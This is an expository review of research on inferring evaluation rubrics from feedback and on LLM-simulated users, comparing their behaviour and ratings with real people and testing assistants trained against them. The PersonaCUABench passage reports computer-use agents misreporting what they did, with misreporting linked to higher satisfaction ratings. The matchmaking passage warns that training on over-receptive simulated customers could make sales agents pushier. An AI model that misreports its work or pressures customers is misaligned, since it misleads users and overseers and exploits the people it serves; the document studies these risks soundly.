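Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, test inferred criteria by using them to predict comments. Their data are documents in which a reviewer has commented on particular passages. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples.
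2. Given the rubric, a document and a passage, the model predicts the reviewer's comment and notes which criteria it used.
3. An LLM judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for raising the same concern at the same level of detail as the real comment.
4. The model revises the rubric in light of the errors, for example by splitting a criterion that is too broad or adding one that is missing.

Yoshida and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds. They then keep the rubric that best predicts comments on a separate set of documents and test it on a third set.

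The model itself adds the reason behind each comment and the range of cases the comment applies to. One reviewer doubted that a student could recruit 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals for a bachelor's thesis. In the first rubric, this comment came under missing methodological detail. The refined rubric also includes whether the study is feasible, which is closer to the reviewer's point.

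Yoshida and colleagues checked the rubrics themselves by comparing them with reference rubrics in six specialist domains. A judge rated how many of the reference criteria each learned rubric covered and how well it avoided inappropriate ones. Refinement improved the combined score in four domains and lowered it in cybersecurity and education. The average rose from 7.69 to 8.31 out of 10, mainly because the refined rubrics covered more of the reference criteria.

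In these six domains, though, the "reviewer" was Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the comments from the reference rubrics. The result shows the method can recover a written rubric from comments that follow it. People's unwritten standards are probably less consistent. The table gives the average scores for predicted comments, including two tasks where people wrote the original comments.

| Comments | Author | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
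|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Person | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Language learners' essays | People | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Six specialist domains | Language model | 1.41 | 3.91 | 4.15 |

The learned rubrics helped much more with the model's comments than with people's, although predictions for the essays were already good without a rubric. The research proposals came from a single reviewer, and the test covered only three of them. Scores on the proposals varied by 0.3 to 0.6 between runs, so the improvement could be due to chance.

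Those reviewers were also commenting on other people's writing, which makes them evaluators rather than users. The same loop could use a user's comments on an assistant's drafts as first-person labels. If Maya asked what "turnover" meant, her question would contradict the prediction that she dislikes introductions, and the model could narrow the criterion. But Yoshida and colleagues give the model only passages that drew a comment, so it never has to predict which passages a reviewer would not comment on. If Maya read an introductory explanation with interest but didn't mention it, this method would have no evidence that the criterion was too broad.

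### A model that imitates the user

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) uses a language model to infer every criterion in the rubric from a person's past choices or reviews, without asking them for criteria or corrections. The model first writes a description of the person's taste in stories. It then takes on that persona, writes three to five criteria, and criticises a draft story for up to seven rounds of revision.

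Ueda and Takayanagi first evaluated the stories with LLM judges. On a dataset of long plots, PREFINE won 67% of comparisons with stories written from the raw history, and 83% with stories revised the same number of times using a fixed, general rubric. These rates leave out about half the comparisons, in which the judge's choice changed when the order of the stories changed. PREFINE also won 69% of comparisons with a version that had the persona but no written rubric. On shorter film synopses, GPT-4o gave both versions the same average rating, 7.49 out of 10.

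They then recruited 14 graduate students, who rated some stories and explained their ratings. Each student later read three new stories for each of four premises and judged them by personal taste. PREFINE had the best average rank, 1.35, compared with 1.98 for revision with the general rubric and 2.67 for stories written from the raw history.

This is better evidence than the LLM judges provide, because the people whose tastes the model had inferred judged the stories themselves. But the study was small and covered only fiction, and no student read a story revised with another student's rubric, so the improvement may come partly from criteria that make a story better for any reader. Students who thought their rubric suited them also scored PREFINE's stories higher, but Ueda and Takayanagi note that some of them may have been generous raters.

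PREFINE uses its rubrics only to revise stories, not to train the model. If a developer used the rubrics as a training reward, the assistant would learn from the persona's standards, including any the model had guessed wrong.

### Criteria from a persona's successes and failures

*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant that keeps notes on a user over many conversations and later uses the notes to answer questions. The user doesn't state any criteria, even indirectly. The training data come from PersonaMem, a benchmark with 20 simulated personas whose preferences change over time.

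The assistant learns only whether its final answer was right, not which of its many edits to the notes helped. A language model therefore compares successful and failed attempts, explains why the failed ones went wrong, and writes criteria for good notes. Some criteria apply to every persona, and others address failures that the shared ones miss. For Malia, whose preferences change often, any preference more than two conversations old counts as out of date under the rubric.

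The rubric only adjusts the reward. When the final answer is right, a word in the notes gets extra credit if a frozen copy of the assistant gives it a higher probability after reading the rubric. The extra credit is at most 14% with the settings Han and colleagues used. A mistaken criterion can't make a failed attempt look successful.

Adding personal criteria to the shared ones raised the share of questions the assistant answered correctly from 70.27% to 76.76% on shorter histories and from 66.01% to 69.45% on longer ones. Han and colleagues also divided the personas into four groups by how often they interacted and how much their preferences changed. For personas high on both, the assistant did 4.4 points worse with personal criteria, perhaps because their preferences changed before the model had enough evidence to update the rubric. The study had only 20 personas, so the figure for one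 group is uncertain.

The method leaves the personal part of a rubric empty if the shared criteria already cover most of a persona's failures. When Han and colleagues removed that check, accuracy on the shorter histories fell to 59.63%, almost 11 points lower than with no personal criteria. Adding personal criteria without evidence that they are needed can therefore be worse than using the same rubric for everyone.

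## Do simulated users act and judge as real users do?

Corrections like Maya's are useful, but many people who get a poor answer probably give up without explaining why. A simulated user, a language model that plays the user, can react to as many drafts as a developer wants, but its reactions help only if they resemble real users' reactions.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user typically works from a goal, such as returning an air purifier, a profile of the person it plays, and the conversation so far. From these it produces the next message:

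next message ~ S( · | goal, profile, history)

S is the language model, and ~ means the message is sampled according to the probabilities S assigns to possible messages. The assistant replies, the reply becomes part of the history, and the simulator writes again. The conversation ends when the simulator produces a stop signal or the exchange reaches a maximum length.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles for simulators: writing the user's messages and rating the assistant. In training, the messages determine which situations the assistant practises on, and the ratings determine which of its responses earn reward. A simulator can be good at one role and bad at the other. For example, it might complain as an annoyed customer would but still give the assistant five stars.

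A simulator with an invented goal and profile fails the source test, but some simulators have real inputs. For example, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses goals that GPT-4o extracted from real conversations. These goals record what a person wanted, but not how that person would react to a new answer. The simulator usually has only population-level information about such reactions, and the studies below test how accurate that information is.

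### People in the simulator's place

Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. They hired 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead. The participants received the same written instructions as the simulators and talked to the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, then filled in a survey about it. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, and each of the 31 simulators attempted all of them.

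The User-Sim Index summarises how closely a simulator resembles the participants, on a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE)) / 6

D1 to D4 cover writing style, how much information the user gives and how early, questions and doubts, and reactions to errors. Each averages the match on several measurable habits, and the match on one habit is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

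where M is the simulator's figure and H is the participants'. For example, 15.3% of the participants' messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a match of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of the participants' and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, a match of only 7.

To compute ECE, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and average these differences. MAE is the average difference between the simulator's survey ratings and the participants', as a share of the rating scale.

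The table shows the components for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator. The "people" column compares the three groups of participants with each other, so it indicates how high a realistic simulator could score.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and doubts (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 |
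| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The 97.4 for people's ratings is suspiciously high. One step on a five-point question is a quarter of the scale, so individual participants can hardly have agreed to within 2.6%. The figure probably compares averages over many ratings, which would make the simulators' ratings look worse than they are. But leaving ratings out of the index hardly changes the gap between people and DeepSeek-V3.1 (91.7 and 76.4).

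More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 74.7. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human scored between 47 and 67.

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed only those, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The participant twice answered "Wrong reservation", but GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and suggested adding bags to a different booking in the meantime.

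Polite customers who volunteer everything are easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. An assistant that can't cope with vague or impatient customers may therefore do well on a benchmark that uses simulated customers.

Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the participants' 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the participants' 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test used one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might still work.

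### Generous ratings

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's ratings of conversations with those of the people who had taken part in them. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55% for its resemblance to a human. They were also higher for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

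τ-bench's own automatic reward was no better a guide to the participants' opinions. It checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in exactly the right state. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. Some of them may have been wrong, like the satisfied raters in *GAUGE*, and the check may also have rejected acceptable solutions. Either way, neither the simulated rating nor the automatic check can stand in for the participants' experience.

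### Customers who could really leave

The people in this study were also playing a role. Someone who has to pretend to return an air purifier doesn't own one and can't decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble. The study kept only the conversations that passed GPT-5's screening for poor role-playing, so the human standard may partly reflect what GPT-5 rates as good role-playing.

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) asks whether simulators have *decision fidelity*, meaning that they move towards or away from a decision as real people do. Chen uses 2,790 real conversations, without assigned roles, between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and 793 of them paid.

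The main test used 374 of these conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers. At up to three points in each conversation, Claude received the real history so far and the parent's demographic profile, then wrote the parent's next message. A language model rated both this message and the real one on a scale of interest: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). Because both messages followed the same history, any difference came from how Claude and the parent responded to it.

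On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps too high for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 steps too high for those who didn't. The table shows the percentage of messages at each stage.

| Customer | Stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers | Resisting | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| Non-buyers | Considering | 21.9 | 40.1 |
| Non-buyers | Deciding | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Buyers | Resisting | 16.0 | 13.6 |
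| Buyers | Considering | 33.7 | 46.6 |

One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked about the price, and another wrote "No need" where the simulated one asked to hear more. The simulator didn't invent purchases, but it made people who were losing interest look as if they were still considering one. The average also makes the match for buyers look closer than it was, since the simulator overstated how many were considering a purchase by 13 points. Presumably it also understated how many were ready to pay, so the errors largely cancelled out.

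Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. On 200 conversations, the error for non-buyers fell to 0.10 steps, but the simulator now understated buyers' interest by 0.19 steps. The difference between the two groups' errors fell only from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to disengage but not which users should.

Part of that difference may be unavoidable. The parent may already have a good idea of whether they will eventually pay, but the simulator isn't given that information. Suppose that after similar conversations, 30% of future non-buyers and 10% of future buyers resist, and that the groups are equally large. A simulator that resists 20% of the time matches customers as a whole, but it resists too rarely for non-buyers and too often for buyers, which is the pattern Chen found. No prompt can correct this if the history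 and profile don't reveal the customer's intention. The new instructions may therefore have helped more than Chen allows, although an average error near zero doesn't prove that the simulator was right at each point in a conversation.

More worryingly for developers, the simulated customers were more receptive to sales pitches than real ones. After the sales agent made a pitch, 75.2% of simulated customers were considering a purchase, compared with 45.3% of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. A developer who tested sales agents on this simulator would overestimate the value of pitching, and training an agent with it could make the agent pushier.

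The results were similar when DeepSeek played the customer, and also when DeepSeek rather than Claude labelled the messages. But no human checked the labels, and the study covers only one service. A parent's polite refusal to a matchmaker may be harder to imitate than a shopper's refusal of a discount.

### When the assistant disagrees with the user

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In each, the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Given the conversation up to that point, simulators wrote the user's next message. An LLM judge then decided whether each real and simulated message pushed back.

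The table gives the percentage of messages in which users pushed back. The figures for real users and GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, come from 1,777 conversations. Those for GPT-6.1 Sol come from slightly more, and those for the Claude models from about 200. In each set of conversations, real users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often after a challenge.

| Who wrote the message | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
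|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 | 19.8 |

Luna pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed as when it disagreed. Sol, Sonnet and Opus came closer to real users in how much the assistant's disagreement changed their behaviour, but they pushed back far too often overall. A simulator can therefore match real users on one of these measures and not the other.

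Luna seems to have reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that an LLM judge considered false, Luna objected in 58.1% of cases and real users in 12.2%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. A simulator like this would greatly overestimate how often users object to an assistant that agrees with their mistakes.

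How insensitive Luna is to challenges depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. If all of these messages count as pushback, the difference between Luna and real users disappears. Claude read 40 of these messages from Luna and found that about half insisted on the original request in different words. If 30% to 50% of such messages count as pushback, Luna's response to a challenge is 5 to 8 points weaker than real users'.

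GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the simulators, and no human labelled the messages by the study's own definition. One of two other judges supported the finding about Luna, and the other found almost no difference between Luna and real users.

Huang also tried two remedies. The first, showing Luna real users' replies from similar conversations, brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not do the same for its sensitivity to challenges. The second told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This raised the effect of a challenge to 12 points, close to real users' 10 on the same conversations. But these instructions described the behaviour being tested, so Luna may simply have been following them. It still objected to about half of the challenges that the judge labelled mistaken.

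### Kinds of behaviour that simulators miss

A simulator can match real users on average even if it leaves out whole groups of them. If half of users write curt commands and half write long explanations, a simulator that always writes medium-length messages matches the average length but doesn't write like either group.

Mehri and colleagues therefore compared the full range of behaviour in real and simulated conversations. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. For each one, a simulator received the goal and talked to an assistant based on Qwen3.5. The comparison then had three steps:

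1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers.
2. An algorithm sorts the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
3. A divergence score compares how real and simulated conversations divide between the groups. It is 0 if the shares are identical.

Fifteen people checked the groups by looking at three descriptions at a time, two from one group and one from another, and they picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

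The divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the 24 simulators on coding, diverged from real users by 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing. The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5, which may explain part of the gap.

When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. It rarely imitated terse, businesslike or commanding users, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed. Zhou and colleagues found similar behavior in customer service, although the real WildChat users were pursuing their own goals.

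Because simulators fail to reproduce different aspects of user behavior, Mehri and colleagues tried picking one of two at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226 for coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 for writing. The coding improvement closed only about a tenth of the gap between Gemini and real users. Some other pairs did worse than the better of their two simulators did alone.

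A realistic overall mix of simulated users doesn't make the individual users realistic, as with the artificial survey respondents in *PersonalLLM*. Real people may be curt because the assistant has just wasted their time, and an assistant can learn from their curtness only if simulated users react to the same things.

### Rating with the full instructions at hand

A simulated user who rates an assistant often knows more than it told the assistant. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for computer-use agents, assistants that operate a web browser. The benchmark has 74 tasks, such as ordering food or comparing products, and 44 personas who differ in age, education, income and other respects. Each task appears once in its original wording and once from each of four personas.

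GPT-5.6-terra plays the persona. Its prompt contains a 37-attribute profile and the original instruction, which is presented as an expert's checklist of everything that would satisfy the user. It has to ask for help in the persona's own words and may leave out details the persona wouldn't mention. The agent sees only this request and the persona's answers to any questions the agent asks. Afterwards, the same model rates its satisfaction as the persona from 1 to 5, again with the profile and checklist in its prompt.

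A rater can realistically have private knowledge, since real users also want things they don't mention, but here that knowledge comes from an expert. Suppose a pensioner asks for a cheap train ticket, and the checklist requires a comparison of three websites. A real pensioner might be delighted with the first cheap ticket, while the simulated one can see from the checklist that two websites are missing. Its rating would combine the persona's taste with the expert's standard, and a developer couldn't tell how much each contributed.

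Across nine agents, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the personas' requests. Satisfaction fell from 4.04 to between 3.10 and 3.59, depending on the type of persona. When the agent met every requirement, personas gave the top rating in 62.7% of cases, while GPT-5.6-terra, rating the original requests without a profile, gave it in 84.1%. The persona's own request therefore seems to affect the rating, as it should.

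The profiles had a limited effect on what the personas wrote. An LLM judge compared the messages with 11 aspects of each profile and found that, on average, 15.4% of those aspects came through clearly. A real person wouldn't mention everything about themselves in one request either. But in 11.1% of conversations, the messages contradicted the profile. About half of the contradictions came from expert personas who were supposed to want every detail but asked for a brief answer.

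The simulated raters also trusted the agents too much. In 56% of 800 failed attempts at tasks such as sending an email or placing an order, the persona believed the agent had finished. After the persona saw what had actually changed on the website, the figure fell to 27%. Some of these failures were reasonable, because the persona had asked the agent to stop for approval. But in others the agent had misreported what it did, and misreporting was associated with higher satisfaction.

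Real users might also believe a false report, so believing one doesn't make the raters unrealistic. It does mean that developers should show raters, human or simulated, what the agent really did. Li and colleagues warn that simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real users.

### Comparing assistants with simulated users

The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which tests simulators on 909 conversations between people and language models about maths problems and documents. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style agreed fairly well with people's judgments of the assistants, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, about three pairs in four typically come out in the same order. *SimulatorArena* then used its best simulators to compare 18 assistants.

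This result is compatible with the inflated ratings that Zhou and colleagues found, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change a rank correlation. Suppose people rate assistant A at 3.5 and assistant B at 3.2. A simulator that adds 0.8 to both still puts A first. But if it adds 0.3 to A and 0.8 to B, B comes first, with 4.0 to A's 3.8.

Simulators are therefore most useful for comparing assistants that treat users in much the same way but differ clearly in ability. If one maths tutor keeps making algebra mistakes and another doesn't, a simulated student will probably favour the better tutor. Simulators are much less reliable when the assistants differ in ways that simulated users react to unrealistically. They overrate a pushy sales agent, for example, because simulated customers never lose interest. They also underrate an agent that is good at helping vague or curt customers,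 because simulated customers are rarely like that.

A developer can look for this problem by checking whether a simulator reacts to a deliberately bad assistant as people do. *ConvApparel*, a study of shopping conversations, reports that a simulator trained only on good interactions passed such a test.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. A small lead with a single simulator is therefore weak evidence that one assistant is better. A lead that holds with several simulators is less likely to depend on one model's behavior, but all of them may be too cooperative in the same way.

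Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Developers would report whether the assistants' ranking stayed the same and give separate figures for simulator behaviour, task outcomes and ratings.

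## Does training against simulated users help real users?

A simulated user can be too polite and too easily pleased and still give an assistant useful practice. The outcome test can show whether it does, by checking whether real people prefer the trained assistant. The test is expensive because every new assistant needs new participants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran it on assistants that differed only in the simulator used for training. They point out that earlier studies often tested an assistant only on the simulator it had trained with.

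### One training step

Suh and colleagues took users' goals from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. A training step works as follows:

1. The language model Qwen3-32B reads a real conversation and summarises what the user wanted, such as turning a website into a PDF. The simulator receives this *intent*, but the assistant does not.
2. The simulator and the assistant talk for up to five exchanges, or until the simulator ends the conversation.
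3. Two LLM judges read the intent and the conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant addressed the intent and how useful and clear it was. The reward is their average score.
4. The assistant has five conversations from the same starting point. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for rubrics, makes the replies in the better ones more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

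Each reply in a conversation receives the whole conversation's score, so a clarifying question can earn reward if it leads to a better answer two turns later.

The simulator affects training through the conversations it makes likely:

P(conversation) = Π S(message | intent, history) · π(reply | history)

S is the simulator, π is the assistant's policy, and the product runs over all the exchanges. Training changes π and leaves S fixed. One run takes three days on eight GPUs and involves about 100,000 simulated conversations, which would hardly be practical to hold with people.

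### Four simulated users

Suh and colleagues built four simulators from the same model, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Written by the simulator | Prompted model with a standard description of a user |
| Role-play with real openings | From WildChat | As above |
| Role-play with personas | From WildChat | Prompted model with a persona picked at random |
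| Trained simulator | From WildChat | Model fine-tuned on real users' messages |

The standard description tells the model to be vague at first, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. The personas include an impatient user, a careless typist and someone who asks side questions that the assistant can't answer.

The trained simulator follows the method behind UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue*. UserLM learns to predict the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, including a marker for the end of the conversation. It also receives a summary of the user's intent, because without one the researchers could not steer the simulator towards a particular task. They kept the summary general because the simulator just repeated the details of a fully detailed one.

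UserLM predicts real users' messages far better than a prompted model does. On PRISM, a dataset it had not trained on, its perplexity was 7.4, compared with 36.3 for a prompted Llama model of the same size. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model was on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely options. Naous and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worked better when it started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and that better assistants were worse at simulating users.

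The UserLM experiments tested assistants rather than training them. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. The lower figure may well be more realistic, although the score would also fall if UserLM garbled the task.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their own simulator on users' messages from about 269,000 English WildChat conversations. They put each person's conversations entirely in either the training data or the test data, so the simulator could not do well by remembering someone's habits.

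### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants picked a topic from a list and answered a few questions about what they had in mind, such as who the readers would be. They then sent at least five messages. After each message, they chose between side-by-side replies from two unnamed assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

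The table shows how often participants chose the first assistant in each pair, with ties counted as half. At least 90 people judged each pair.

| Comparison | Share of choices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play vs starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained simulator vs starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained simulator vs basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

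Training with basic role-play therefore made no detectable difference to people, but training with the trained simulator did. Participants chose the assistant trained with that simulator over the old one 58.1% of the time, a moderate improvement. They often called its replies more personal and natural, but some who wanted a short text found them too long.

The study does not show that the improvement came entirely from fine-tuning the simulator. Basic role-play was the weakest of the three role-playing simulators, and it wrote its own opening messages, while the trained simulator's conversations began with real ones. Some of the 57.3% may come from those real openings. People did not compare the trained simulator's assistant with an assistant trained against role-play that used real openings or personas.

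### A benchmark of real conversations

For those comparisons, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant reads a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Each conversation comes with a checklist of about 11 items, and three LLM judges that weren't used in training vote on whether the reply satisfies each item. The assistant that satisfies more items wins the comparison. The table covers the assistants with 3 billion parameters.

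| Training | Checklist items satisfied | Trained simulator's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 68.4% |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 63.9% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 58.5% |
| Trained simulator | 61.5% | – |

Real opening messages closed part of the gap, as suspected. Personas added little, since the assistant that also trained with them beat the one trained with real openings alone in only 51.0% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the trained simulator still did better than both, and the ranking was the same for assistants with 1.5 billion parameters. Both sizes are very small by current standards. A leading assistant may already handle vague or curt users well and so gain less from this training.

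The trained simulator's lead over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Whether code works depends mostly on the assistant's ability, while a story has to suit the person who asked for it. The people in the study were all doing writing tasks, so their preferences are weak evidence of how much a coding assistant would benefit.

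A larger simulator produced a better assistant only if the simulator had learned from real users. For role-play with personas, Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model with a newer model of the same size and with one of 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of items, not significantly more than the 57.7% with the original model. With trained simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures were 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The assistant from the 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the other two, which did not clearly differ. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a real user, whereas a larger trained simulator imitates users more closely.

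An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that a simulator may not be needed. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant on real WildChat conversations. At each user message, it wrote a single reply, which the same judges scored. This assistant satisfied 61.0% of WildBench items and won 49.3% of comparisons against the trained simulator's assistant, nearly a tie. WildBench favours this training because it also tests single replies to real conversations. In longer conversations with simulators, the trained simulator's assistant scored slightly higher, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. No people compared the two assistants. This evidence suggests that including real users' messages in training matters more than including simulated conversations.

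### Trying each assistant with other simulators

An assistant trained with one simulator may improve only in conversations with that simulator. To check for this, Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator. They also fine-tuned a second simulator on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT, and used it only for testing. The table gives the judges' scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

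| Simulator in the test | Starting model | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Testing only with basic role-play would have shown almost no difference between the assistants. When tested with the second trained simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play fell almost 10 points behind. The assistant trained with the first trained simulator came first in every test, even with role-players it had never trained with. But both trained simulators came from the same website and the same method, so doing well with them doesn't show that an assistant would do well with people.

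Suh and colleagues also found that the advantage of training with the trained simulator over role-play with real openings grew as conversations went on. When the two resulting assistants talked to the trained simulator, both scored lower in later turns, but the role-play assistant's scores fell faster. When they talked to the role-player, their scores stayed about level. The role-player's orderly follow-up messages probably gave its assistant little practice with conversations that go badly.

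Trained simulators learn how people respond to the versions of ChatGPT in their data. As the assistant changes during training, it may write replies unlike any of these, making the simulator's responses less reliable. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. However, this gives the assistant less practice at planning ahead.

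### Whose standard the judges applied

The trained simulator brings population-level information about real users into training. From English-language messages that people sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, it learned how they phrase requests, what they leave out and when they stop replying. Fine-tuning with the simulator gives the assistant practice with such users, but it doesn't change what counts as a helpful reply.

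That standard comes from the judges and their instructions, which were the same for every user. The judges also rely on summaries of what each user wanted. Qwen3-32B wrote these summaries and was one of the two judges, so the same model inferred what the user wanted and judged whether the assistant had provided it.

In the 60/40 example, the summary might be "wants an explanation of photosynthesis" for every user, whichever length they prefer. The judges can see when a simulated user asks for something shorter and reward the assistant for complying, but their instructions don't cover a user who just leaves. A real user may leave because the answer was perfect or because it was hopeless. The instructions also allow the top score only for replies with thorough information, which may be why some participants found the resulting assistant long-winded.

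When the second trained simulator played the user, the judges scored the assistant trained with basic role-play 12 points above the starting model, yet participants chose it over that model only 50.6% of the time. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the judges scored conversations on many subjects while participants did only writing tasks. But they suggest that a realistic simulator doesn't make up for a judge whose standards differ from the user's.

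### Letting the simulated user give the rating

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues tried to do without the outside judge in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). Before each message, their simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5 that serves as the assistant's reward. The assistant never sees this assessment. In one example, the simulator rates a reply 2 for misunderstanding its setup, then tells the assistant only "try something different".

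WildChat's users did not leave such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversation, including the user's next message. That message is often only weak evidence of how the user reacted. Gemini classed 85% of the reactions as neutral, 14% as criticism and 1% as praise. So for most turns, the rating is largely Gemini's opinion of the reply.

For the three sizes of trained simulator, ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with those of real people in *SimulatorArena*, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. Training on inferred ratings evidently helped, but agreement with users is still modest.

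They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators and rewards, and measured how many WildBench checklist items it satisfied.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulator's rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | Outside judge | 40.6% |
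| Fine-tuned on messages and inferred ratings | Simulator's rating | 41.4% |

The differences between the trained assistants are small, given that the same assistant's scores varied by up to about a point when it answered the questions again. The clearest benefit of training without a judge is that it took less than half the computation.

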